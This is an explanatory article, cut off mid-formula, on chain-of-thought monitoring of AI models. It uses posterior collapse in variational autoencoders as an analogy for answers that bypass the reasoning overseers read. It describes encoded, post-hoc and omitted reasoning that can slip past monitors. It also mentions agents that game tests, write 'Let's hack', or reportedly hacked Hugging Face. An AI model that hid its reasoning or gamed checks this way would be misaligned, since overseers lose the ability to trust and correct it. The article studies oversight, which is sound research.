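# Posterior collapse and the bypassing of monitored reasoning in AI models

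## Intermediate channels and why overseers read them

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model oversees an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Overseers who rely on this method assume that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers have closely studied how a similar dependence can disappear in the variational autoencoder, an older kind of model that compresses data into a short code and then rebuilds the data from it. The part that rebuilds the data sometimes stops using the code altogether, which is called posterior collapse.

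Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs, to repair a function that fails its tests. The agent writes three paragraphs about the bug and then changes one file. A second model checks the paragraphs for signs of cheating, such as a plan to rewrite the tests and leave the function broken. It finds none and approves the change. If the developer then deletes the paragraphs, has the agent answer at once, and gets the same change, the agent did not need the paragraphs to produce it. They may still be true, but the lack of signs of cheating in them is weaker evidence about the change than it first appeared.

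### The channel and the path around it

The agent's paragraphs are an intermediate channel, a representation between input and output that should carry the information the output depends on. The downstream module is the part of the system that reads the channel and produces the output. A side path is any route from input to output that bypasses the channel.

```
input --> intermediate channel --> downstream module --> output
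input --> (side path) -----------> downstream module --> output
```

For the coding agent, the input is the developer's request and the existing code. The downstream module is the same language model that wrote the paragraphs. When it writes the edit, it still has the request and the code in its context, so it can use them directly through the side path. A bypass occurs when the side path determines the output and the channel's content makes little or no difference to it. Whether that happens depends largely on how much the downstream module can do without the channel, so the problem particularly affects capable systems.

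Reliance and informativeness are different quantities. Reliance is how much the output changes when somebody changes the channel's content. Informativeness is how much a reader of the channel learns about the output or its causes. If a student copies an answer and then writes a correct derivation, the page is informative, but the answer didn't rely on it. A system can also rely heavily on notes that nobody else can decipher. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a related gap. On a task about security vulnerabilities, they found evidence of a representation inside the models that influenced behaviour, but even a monitor with the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common label.

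### Terms from the autoencoder

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain or produce data but that the data do not record directly. In an image of a handwritten digit, the pixels are the data, and the digit's identity and the slant of the handwriting could be latent variables. An encoder is a network that maps data to the latent variable. In a variational autoencoder, it returns a probability distribution over latent values, not a single value. A decoder maps a latent value back to data. The latent variable is the intermediate channel, and the decoder is the downstream module. The prior is the distribution over latent values before the model receives any particular piece of data, and it is usually a plain bell curve.

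The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution *q* lies from another, *p*:

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*z*) log₂ [*q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)]

The sum is over the possible values *z*, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. For example, a latent variable might have two values, each with a prior probability of one half. If the encoder's output for a picture is also half and half, the divergence is 0. If the output is three quarters and one quarter, the divergence is about 0.19 bits, and if it gives one value a probability of 1, the divergence is 1 bit.

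Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For data and a latent variable, it is the average KL divergence of the latent distribution for each piece of data from the overall latent distribution. If there are two equally common pictures, a latent variable that always identifies the right one carries 1 bit, and one that identifies it three times out of four carries 0.19 bits. After posterior collapse, the latent variable has the same distribution for both pictures and carries no information about them. Mutual information does not measure causation, so a justification composed after an answer was reached can still share a great deal of information with that answer.

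### Reasoning models and their monitors

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write extended reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. Most of this training is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the final answers but not the CoTs, and an update makes the CoTs that led to good answers more probable.

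Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, write that chains of thought (CoTs) can serve as latent variables in a model's computation. They compare CoTs with activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Training that rewards only the answer treats the two in much the same way, shaping CoTs only through their contribution to that answer. This makes CoTs attractive to overseers, because training directly penalises a model for showing an intention to cheat in its outputs but not in its CoT.

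OpenAI built its practice on that reasoning. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if training does not supervise a model's chain of thought (CoT), the model has no direct incentive to keep misaligned aims out of it. He says OpenAI hid the CoT of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to keep supervision pressure off it. He also reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing".

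A monitor is a person or model that reads the CoT, the actions or both to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covered 24 test environments, and in almost every setting a monitor with the CoT did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Those results predate OpenAI's current models. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught them had it been running. That is a developer's judgement in hindsight about its own tool, but it explains why developers want to keep CoT monitoring working.

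### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from the large AI companies and elsewhere, gave two reasons to expect the CoT to contain something worth reading. They call them necessity and propensity.

Necessity comes from the layout of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. Later positions in the text can draw on results from earlier positions, but a result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only through a written token, which the top of the stack produces and the bottom then takes as input. In a model with 60 layers and no CoT, the computation behind the first token of the answer can run through at most 60 layers in sequence, however long the prompt is. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer,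 the longest sequence is about 60,000 layers, but it has to pass through the written tokens repeatedly.

So a transformer must use its CoT as working memory when a task needs enough steps in series. This follows from the architecture, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the tokens carry. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong habit of using words roughly as people use them.

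The argument supports oversight only if the behaviour an overseer fears most also needs long reasoning. The paper considers this likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, but leaves the general question open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which makes the AI industry's own case for CoT monitoring, concedes that the method will miss harms that need no complex reasoning. As models become able to work out more in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

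Propensity, the less reliable reason, is the tendency of models to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have repeatedly found models announcing misdeeds in the CoT with phrases as blunt as "Let's hack", although it is unclear how much of this the tasks required and how much was habit. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some support for relying on propensity, since a model that cannot easily control its CoT cannot easily keep things out of it. Davies and Bearman note that by September the company was reporting substantially greater control in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Such a tendency can fade from one model generation to the next. Necessity is more reliable because it does not depend on a model's inclinations, but it applies to fewer cases.

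The distinction also affects how to interpret the experiments. Many demonstrations that CoTs misrepresent a model's reasoning use questions the model could have answered directly. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak argued that such tests overstate the problem, because a model can answer easy questions with reasoning that is merely performative.

### Four ways a channel can fail an overseer

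The output may bypass the channel. For example, if a user pastes in a sum together with its answer, the model might write out a full derivation and then copy the answer from the prompt. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a small open model to do this by appending the correct answer to each puzzle, and call the result post-hoc reasoning. The derivation can be correct and legible, so reading it more carefully does not expose the problem.

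A channel can also be nearly empty. A model asked for a difficult integral might write "let me work this out" and then the right result. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". A long CoT can be empty too. Liu and colleagues trained another version of their model on puzzles whose CoTs came from unrelated tasks, such as a question about a binary string paired with a page of calendar arithmetic. A model can still use the extra tokens to compute, since each one brings another pass through the layers. Liu and colleagues call this internalised reasoning. The length of the text may therefore affect the answer even when a reader can learn nothing from its content.

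In encoded reasoning, the model relies on text whose meaning a reader cannot recover. For example, an agent might write "the kettle is warm" to mean "carry the seven", following a convention it acquired in training. Liu and colleagues produced a simple version by training a model on CoTs in which numerals and key terms were replaced according to a fixed codebook. Outside the laboratory, departures from plain language are usually less systematic. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misaligned agents that included "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' CoTs, presumably because the originals were too hard to follow.

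The remaining failure poses the biggest problem for the necessity argument. A model can work through a patient's hormone levels line by line and reach the right diagnosis without mentioning the patient's sex, even though that was the deciding factor. The written reasoning is then incomplete, although the model relies on it and anyone can read it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, measured this on a task with ten possible thyroid diagnoses. They removed one fact at a time from the patient's description, sampled a thousand or more CoTs with and without it, and compared how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached the correct diagnosis. To rule out post-hoc reasoning, they kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when made to answer without a CoT. The patient's sex still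 influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the model almost never reasoned from it in the CoTs.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex had bypassed the written reasoning and influenced the answer only at the last moment. They took CoTs written without the fact and inserted it only once the model had settled on an answer, holding the earlier reasoning fixed. About 7% of the effect survived, so most of the influence ran through the written reasoning, apparently as a slight bias spread over many steps, without being visibly mentioned there. They explain that "necessary" covers several cases. A task may need a CoT even though the monitored fact does not, or the fact may influence reasoning that is mainly about something else. They expect monitoring to be reliable only where the fact itself requires a long, unbroken stretch of reasoning, which remains a hypothesis. The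 models were small (31 billion parameters at most) and the tasks harmless, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown. The result is still a counterexample to the claim that "if the model needs the CoT, the CoT will show it".

Omission and bypass are easy to confuse from outside. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint had swayed a model, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model ignored its CoT or used it and left the hint out. Davies and Bearman class both post-hoc reasoning and encoded reasoning as ways for a CoT to be unfaithful. That grouping suits a disclosure checklist, but the comparison with autoencoders requires separating the two, because the output depends on the CoT text only in encoded reasoning.

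Posterior collapse is a model of both the bypassed channel and the nearly empty one. In a collapsed autoencoder, the latent variable carries no information about the data, and the decoder produces its output without it. In a CoT, either condition can occur without the other, as when a model fluently derives an answer already in the prompt. Collapse is the wrong model for encoded reasoning and for the unmentioned fact in the diagnosis, because in both cases the output still depends on what passes through the channel.

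## Posterior collapse, with a worked example

Using the latent variable in a variational autoencoder (VAE) has a cost. If the decoder can do nearly as well without it, training may produce a model that doesn't use it at all. Both the cost and the benefit appear in the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the quantity that VAE training maximises. For data *x* and a latent variable *z*:

ELBO = E_q[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

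Here *p*(*z*) is the prior, *q*(*z*|*x*) is the encoder's output for *x*, and *p*(*x*|*z*) is the probability the decoder gives to *x* when it receives *z*. E_q is an average over latent values drawn from *q*(*z*|*x*).

The first term measures reconstruction. It is 0 if the decoder gives the original data a probability of 1, and −1 bit if the probability is one half. The second term, the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the prior, is zero only if the two are identical. The negative ELBO is a loss in bits, equal to the reconstruction loss plus the KL divergence, and the model is trained to lower this total.

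### What the latent variable costs

Let *q*(*z*) be the encoder's average output over the whole dataset. For any *x* and *z*,

log [*q*(*z*|*x*) / *p*(*z*)] = log [*q*(*z*|*x*) / *q*(*z*)] + log [*q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)]

Averaging both sides over the data and the encoder's output gives

average KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = *I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

where *I*(*x*; *z*) is the mutual information between the data and the latent variable. Neither part can be negative, so a latent variable that carries one bit about the data costs at least one bit.

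Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, derived this split and measured both parts in a small VAE trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With two latent dimensions, the average KL term was 7.41 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), of which 7.20 was mutual information. With twenty dimensions, the KL term was 20.2 nats, but only 10.67 of those were mutual information. The other 9.53 came from the mismatch between the encoder's average output and the prior.

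A model can therefore have a positive KL term even when its latent code carries no information about the input. If the prior is a fair coin and the encoder returns heads for every picture, the KL term is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder case in a model of Yelp reviews. Early in training, the model's KL term rose while the mutual information stayed small, and the model later collapsed.

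### The same objective in another form

The prior and the decoder together imply a distribution over latent values for each piece of data. By Bayes' rule it is *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*) / *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the whole model gives to the data, averaged over the prior. This distribution is the true posterior, and the encoder's output is an approximation to it. Replacing *p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*) with *p*(*x*) *p*(*z*|*x*) in the ELBO gives

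ELBO = log *p*(*x*) − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*|*x*))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log *p*(*x*). Statisticians call *p*(*x*) the evidence, which is why the ELBO is named the evidence lower bound. *Amortized Variational Inference*, a review by Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022), shows that for a fixed decoder and prior, raising the ELBO is the same as bringing the encoder's output closer to the true posterior.

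In this form, the objective has one term for how well the model fits the data and one for how far the encoder is from the true posterior. Neither term rewards the latent variable for carrying information.

### What counts as collapse

He and colleagues define posterior collapse as a local optimum of training at which

*q*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*) for every *x*

By this definition, the encoder's output in a collapsed model matches the true posterior exactly, but the true posterior is the same for every *x*. This is because the decoder gives *x* the same probability whatever *z* it receives.

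He and colleagues also name two partial states that can occur during training. In model collapse, *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*), so the decoder ignores the latent variable *z* even if the encoder puts information in it. In inference collapse, *q*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*), so the encoder puts no information in *z* even if the decoder would respond to it. They tracked both distributions on artificial sequences and found a stage at which the decoder had begun to depend on *z* for some of the data while the encoder still returned roughly the prior.

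*Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) points out that if the true posterior collapses, the encoder's output also collapses once the encoder has had time to adjust, because the prior is then the correct output. But the encoder's output can also collapse while the true posterior still differs somewhat from the prior.

A latent variable usually has many dimensions, so collapse can also be partial in the sense that only some of them collapse. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reports that this is more common than all of them collapsing. A widely used rule counts a dimension as collapsed if the encoder's mean output for it barely varies across the data (a variance of 0.01 or less). Clapham and colleagues compared this rule with their own entropy-based one on 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on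 fewer than 1% of dimensions.

They also found that the tiny variations in some collapsed dimensions, once rescaled, still revealed properties of the data, such as an image's class, so those dimensions don't meet the exact definition of collapse. But the decoder normally receives a noisy sample rather than the mean, and the noise swamps such small variations. Somebody inspecting the encoder could therefore learn things from the channel that the decoder can barely use.

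### Two bits of data

Suppose each piece of data consists of two bits that always agree, so it is either 00 or 11, with equal probability. No model can describe this data in less than 1 bit on average. The latent variable is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the prior.

A separate decoder predicts each bit from *z* alone, without using the other bit. If it ignores *z*, the best it can do is give each bit a probability of one half. That gives 00 a probability of one quarter and a loss of 2 bits, because half of the decoder's probability goes to 01 and 10, which never occur. If the encoder instead sets *z* to the value the two bits share, the decoder can copy that value to both bits. The reconstruction loss is then zero and the KL term is 1 bit, so the total loss is 1 bit instead of 2.

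A sequential decoder receives the first bit as input when it predicts the second, so it can predict the second without *z*. If it ignores *z*, its reconstruction loss is 1 bit for the first bit and zero for the second, which it copies from the first. If it uses *z*, the reconstruction loss is zero but the KL term is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit either way, so the objective doesn't favour using the latent variable.

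A small error in the encoder breaks the tie in favor of ignoring *z*. Suppose the sequential decoder sets the first bit equal to *z* three times out of four and then copies the first bit to the second. This model still fits the data perfectly. For the data 00, the true posterior gives *z* = 0 a probability of 0.75. If the encoder gives it 0.9, the encoder's KL divergence from the true posterior is about 0.1 bit. The reconstruction term is 0.57 bits and the KL divergence from the prior is 0.53 bits, for a total loss of 1.1 bits. The loss is only 1 bit if the model ignores *z*, so training teaches it to do that.

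| Decoder | Cost ignoring *z* | Cost using *z*, exact encoder | Cost using *z*, encoder off by 0.1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2 bits | 1 bit | about 1.1 bits |
| Sequential | 1 bit | 1 bit | about 1.1 bits |

In a system this small, the encoder could learn to return 0.75, which would restore the tie, but the example assumes that something prevents this. In real VAEs, the encoder usually can't match the true posterior exactly, because it typically has to return a bell curve with independent dimensions, while the true posterior can have a more complicated shape. The separate decoder would still use *z* even if the encoder's error were many times larger, because ignoring *z* would worsen the objective by almost a full bit.

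The partial states are unstable in this example because once either module ignores the latent variable *z*, the total is lowest when the other ignores it too. If the encoder always returns the prior while the sequential decoder still follows *z* three times out of four, the total is 1.21 bits, and the decoder can lower it to 1 by ignoring *z*. If the encoder sets *z* correctly but the decoder ignores it, the total is 2 bits, and the encoder can lower it to 1 by returning the prior.

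Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) generalized the contrast between the two decoders in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives*. They proved that a collapsed model can fit the data perfectly if and only if the decoder's independence assumptions are true of the data. The separate decoder assumes the two bits are independent given *z*, so if it ignores *z* it assumes they are simply independent, which is false. The sequential decoder makes no such assumption. Melis and colleagues say this is why collapse is less common in image models whose decoders predict each pixel or patch separately.

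In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) tested a case close to the tie. They generated data from a hidden binary variable plus noise, so that each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable. Their VAE could model the data perfectly with or without its latent variable. Trained on the ELBO, it matched the data almost exactly, but its average KL term, an upper limit on the mutual information, was only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to keep that term near 0.5 nats, it matched the data just as well and recovered the hidden variable, so the model was able to use its latent variable but the ELBO did not favor doing so. The results were essentially the same across dozens of random starting points.

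### Discovery in text models

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) gave the first detailed account of collapse in text. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it and has no separate representation of the whole sentence. Bowman and colleagues wanted to add a latent variable that would capture whole-sentence properties such as topic and style. Their encoder read a sentence and produced a distribution over latent values, and the decoder, a recurrent network, rebuilt the sentence word by word from a sample from that distribution.

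During training, the decoder predicted each word with the true preceding words as input. Those words are the side path, like the first bit in the example. Except in "vanishingly rare cases", most training runs with most settings produced an encoder that returned the prior for every sentence, with a KL term of zero. The system had become an ordinary language model with an unused encoder attached, and it fit the data about as well as a plain language model. Earlier VAEs for images had mostly avoided this. Bowman and colleagues attribute the difference to the image models' much weaker decoders, which predicted pixels independently.

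Phasing in the KL term gradually (annealing) and hiding some of the preceding words (word dropout) kept some information in the latent variable, but the VAE still did not improve on the plain language model. On a standard collection of news text, the plain model's loss was 100 and the VAE's was 101, of which 2 came from the KL term.

### Why a strong decoder can do without the latent variable

Bowman and colleagues treated collapse mainly as a training problem. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016), Chen, Kingma and colleagues argued that for most practical VAEs with a strong decoder, even perfect training should leave the latent variable unused. They treated the VAE as a method for sending data in as few bits as possible.

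The sender and receiver both have the model. The sender uses the encoder to choose a *z* for the data, sends *z* in a code based on the prior, and then sends *x* in a code based on the decoder. On average the two parts cost −log *p*(*z*) and −log *p*(*x*|*z*) bits. But this overstates the cost, because the encoder returns a distribution and leaves the exact choice of *z* open. Instead of choosing at random, the sender can let the bits of some other message determine the choice. Once the receiver has recovered *x*, it can run the same encoder and read those bits back, which refunds −log *q*(*z*|*x*) bits. Information theorists call the scheme bits-back coding, and its net cost is

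E_q[log *q*(*z*|*x*) − log *p*(*z*) − log *p*(*x*|*z*)] = −ELBO

In the 1.1-bit case above, sending *z* takes 1 bit, sending the data takes 0.57 bits, and bits-back coding recovers 0.47 bits. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) uses this equivalence to compress files, since training a model to maximise the ELBO also minimises the expected message length.

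By the second form of the ELBO, the message's length in bits is −log *p*(*x*) plus the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior. The first term averages at least the entropy of the data, which is the shortest average length any code can achieve. A sequential decoder can in principle reach that minimum without *z*, because the probability of any sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Using *z* can't shorten the message further, and it makes the message longer if the encoder doesn't match the true posterior exactly. If the decoder ignores *z*, the true posterior is the prior, which the encoder can easily match, so the extra length disappears.

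Chen and colleagues conclude that a VAE's decoder models whatever information it can without the latent variable *z*, and only the remainder is encoded in *z*.

The argument requires the decoder to come close to the minimum by itself, which a finite network trained on finite data may not do. It also requires the encoder to remain inexact, which Chen and colleagues expected of most practical models, "at least in the near future". They were judging the methods of 2016, and the extra bits from an inexact encoder are not inherent to coding. Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* that a coder built on tighter bounds than the ELBO can in theory reduce these extra bits towards zero. Without them, a strong decoder would do equally well with or without *z*, so the objective still would not favour using it.

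### A good score with an empty channel

Collapse barely changes a model's overall loss. On a collection of Yahoo texts averaging about 79 words each, He and colleagues measured a loss of 329.0 for a standard VAE and 328.0 for a plain language model of the same type. The VAE's KL term, mutual information and number of active latent dimensions were all zero. On Yelp reviews, the losses were 358.3 and 358.1. In *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, Long, Cao and Cheung (2019) repeated the comparison on Yahoo and measured 328.6 for a VAE that had collapsed just as completely. A developer who looked only at the total loss would see a difference of 0.3% or less and no sign that a component had stopped working.

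He and colleagues also trained a VAE that did use its latent variable, by updating the encoder more often, and its loss on Yahoo was 326.7. So the collapsed model was not the best available, contrary to what the coding argument would suggest, but the improvement was less than 1%.

The problem persists in recent models. VADD is a language model that combines a latent variable with diffusion, generating text by gradually filling in masked words. *E-MoE* (2026) reports that VADD's KL term fell to about 0.14 nats per token and stayed there despite annealing.

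When the decoder is a pretrained language model, training starts close to the collapsed solution. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) tried to add a latent variable that would select a model's strategy for solving a problem, such as which sorting algorithm to use. The original model could already produce its full range of answers without the variable, so ignoring it was optimal under the ELBO from the start. During training, the system reproduced the original model's answers increasingly faithfully, while the KL term collapsed and the latent variable showed little relation to the strategies. Altabaa and Lafferty could still read information about the strategy from the original model's internal activations, but training had not moved that information into the latent variable.

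## Why a decoder stops using its latent variable

In some models, ignoring the latent variable *z* is the best way to satisfy the training objective, so even perfect training would end in collapse. In others, a better solution exists but training fails to reach it. Researchers disagree about which is more common. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier papers that attribute collapse to the approximation behind the ELBO, the optimisation procedure, or the design of the model.

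### The price of the code

The oldest explanation is that the KL term penalises information in *z*, and a strong decoder gains too little from that information to offset the penalty. Chen and colleagues' coding argument makes this precise and also implies that a developer can choose what *z* carries by choosing what else the decoder sees. An image decoder that predicts each pixel from a small window of neighbouring pixels can model texture without *z*, but it still needs *z* for the overall shape of an object, which extends beyond the window. Chen and colleagues note that their argument holds only if training optimises the ELBO well.

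He and colleagues reduced the penalty for using *z* by multiplying the KL term by a weight below 1. At a weight of 0.8, their VAE for Yahoo texts still collapsed. At 0.4, *z* carried 2.8 nats of information about each text, and the loss was 328.7, about the same as the collapsed model's 329.0. A lower penalty therefore does make the model use *z*, as the explanation predicts. At 0.2, the mutual information rose only to 3.3 nats, while the loss rose to 332.2. The KL term was 19.1 nats, so most of it was mismatch with the prior and not information about the text.

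### An encoder that falls behind

He and colleagues also avoided collapse with the KL penalty at full weight, which suggests that the penalty is not the whole explanation. They start from the second form of the ELBO, which penalises any mismatch between the encoder's output and the true posterior. At the start of training, both distributions are close to the prior. The decoder then begins to depend on *z*, because this helps it fit the data, and the true posterior moves away from the prior. But the encoder lags behind and still returns samples almost unrelated to the data, so the decoder receives noise.

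Training can close the gap between the encoder's output and the true posterior in two ways. The encoder can learn to match the true posterior, or the decoder can stop depending on *z*, which makes the true posterior equal to the prior. If the encoder learns too slowly, the decoder stops depending on *z* first. The encoder's best output is then the prior, and no small change to either module alone improves the objective.

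To observe this, He and colleagues trained a VAE with a one-dimensional latent variable on 16,000 artificial sequences of ten symbols. At four stages of training, they plotted 500 other sequences as points. Each point's horizontal position was the mean of the true posterior for that sequence, and its vertical position was the mean of the encoder's output. If the two means had matched, the points would have lain along the diagonal. They all started at the origin, where both means match the prior's. They then spread along the horizontal axis but barely moved vertically, because the encoder lagged behind the true posterior. By the end of training, they had returned to the origin.

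He and colleagues then changed the training schedule. Before each decoder update, they updated the encoder until the objective stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 updates. The points now spread out along the diagonal and stayed there. On Yahoo texts, the same change raised the mutual information from zero to 3.0 nats. On Yelp reviews, they also tried fixed numbers of encoder updates per decoder update, and the mutual information was 1.0 nat with 10 updates, 2.5 with 30, and 2.8 with 50. These were single runs, but the steady increase is good evidence that the lag causes collapse in these models.

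It is weaker evidence that the collapsed solution was inferior, because the new schedule alone lowered the loss on Yahoo by only 0.8, to 328.2, about the same as the plain language model's. These figures are also close estimates of −log *p*(*x*), which can rank two models differently from the ELBO.

### When every latent value is equivalent

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, explain collapse without referring to the encoder. They call a latent variable non-identifiable, for a given dataset and decoder parameters, if *p*(*x*|*z*) is the same for every value of *z*. They prove that the true posterior collapses if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable.

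The proof uses only Bayes' rule, *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*) *p*(*x*|*z*) / *p*(*x*). If *p*(*x*|*z*) is the same for every *z*, it equals its average over the prior, which is *p*(*x*). Then *p*(*x*|*z*) and *p*(*x*) cancel, leaving *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*). Conversely, if *p*(*z*|*x*) = *p*(*z*), dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by *p*(*z*) gives *p*(*x*|*z*) = *p*(*x*) for every *z*.

The proof uses neither the ELBO nor the training procedure, so collapse can also occur in classical statistical models with exact inference. Wang and colleagues describe a model that picks one of two clusters at random and then generates a data point through a very flexible function. They fit it to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. In one solution, each of the model's clusters matches one of the real ones. In another, each of the model's clusters reproduces the whole dataset, so knowing which cluster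 the model picked reveals nothing about the point. Both solutions reach the highest possible likelihood, so maximising the likelihood does not favour the useful one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse arises mainly from the model and the data. The theorem doesn't fully support this, because it applies to whatever parameters training reaches but doesn't explain how training reaches them. A lagging encoder could drive the decoder to parameters at which *z* is non-identifiable. The theorem also doesn't cover cases in which only the encoder's output collapses, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can happen if the encoder is too restricted.

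Kinoshita and colleagues object that the theorem covers only exact collapse, whereas in practice the posterior usually ends up very close to the prior without equalling it. Wang and colleagues try to prevent collapse with a decoder that gives every latent value a different output distribution, but those distributions could differ so slightly that *z* makes no practical difference. Kinoshita and colleagues therefore require the decoder's output to change by some minimum amount when *z* changes.

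*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) connects posterior collapse to an older problem in statistics, in which the data do not determine an individual's position on a latent scale. It argues that each additional layer of latent variables makes collapse more likely.

### What linear models show

Collapse can happen without a strong decoder. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE whose decoder only multiplies *z* by a matrix and adds a constant. The model treats each coordinate of the data as the decoder's output plus random noise with variance σ². In this simple case, they could work out the optimal solutions exactly.

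Suppose the data vary along some direction with variance λ. The latent variable contributes a variance of *w*² along that direction, and the noise contributes σ². If σ² is less than λ, the best fit makes the total equal λ, so *w*² = λ − σ², and the latent dimension carries ½ log₂(λ/σ²) bits. If σ² is at least λ, the noise alone accounts for all the variation, so the best *w* is zero and the dimension collapses. For example, when λ is 4, the dimension carries 1 bit if the noise variance is 1, half a bit if it is 2, and nothing if it is 4 or more.

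*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding condition for complete collapse, which is that the decoder's noise variance exceeds the data's variance in the direction in which the data vary most.

Lucas and colleagues proved that, for linear VAEs, the ELBO adds no local optima to those of the likelihood, so the KL term does not trap training there. If training also adjusts the noise variance σ², the collapsed local optima disappear, because the model can escape by lowering σ² and using *z* at the same time. Many public VAE implementations instead fix σ² at 1.

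Lucas and colleagues then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on images of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images.

| Initial noise variance | Collapsed if variance stays fixed | Collapsed if training adjusts variance | Final adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1.32 |
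| 1 | 27% | 48% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 1.19 |

When the variance was fixed, more dimensions collapsed as the model assumed more noise, as the linear theory predicts. The pattern was less regular on photographs of faces, where 3% of dimensions collapsed at a variance of 1 but 33% collapsed at 0.1.

The runs with an adjustable variance all ended with similar variances, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 23% to 74%, depending on the starting value. The linear theory does not predict this difference. Training must have settled into different local optima. Fewer collapsed dimensions did not always mean a better model. The run whose variance started at 1 reached the best ELBO, about −1011, with 48% of its dimensions collapsed, while the run with 23% collapsed reached only −1031.

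Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, proved that even a slightly nonlinear decoder can create a collapsed local optimum. Their decoder sets small values to zero and shrinks the rest slightly. However small this effect is, some datasets have both a solution that reconstructs the data perfectly and a collapsed local optimum, even if training can adjust the noise variance. They also found that deeper autoencoders reconstructed their data less well, even without a KL term. In a VAE, poor reconstruction keeps the learned noise variance high, and a high enough variance causes collapse. So a network that is hard to train can collapse for reasons that have little to do with the KL penalty for using *z*.

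### When the decoder also sees an input

A conditional VAE generates an output *y* from an input *x* and a latent variable *z*. For example, it might complete an image from one corner. The encoder sees both *x* and *y* during training. The decoder sees *x* and *z*, so it can use information from *x* without relying on *z*. Of the VAEs in this section, the conditional VAE is the most similar to a reasoning model, which still has the question in its context when it writes the answer.

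Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, worked out the best solution for the linear version exactly. A latent dimension collapses if

θ < βη²

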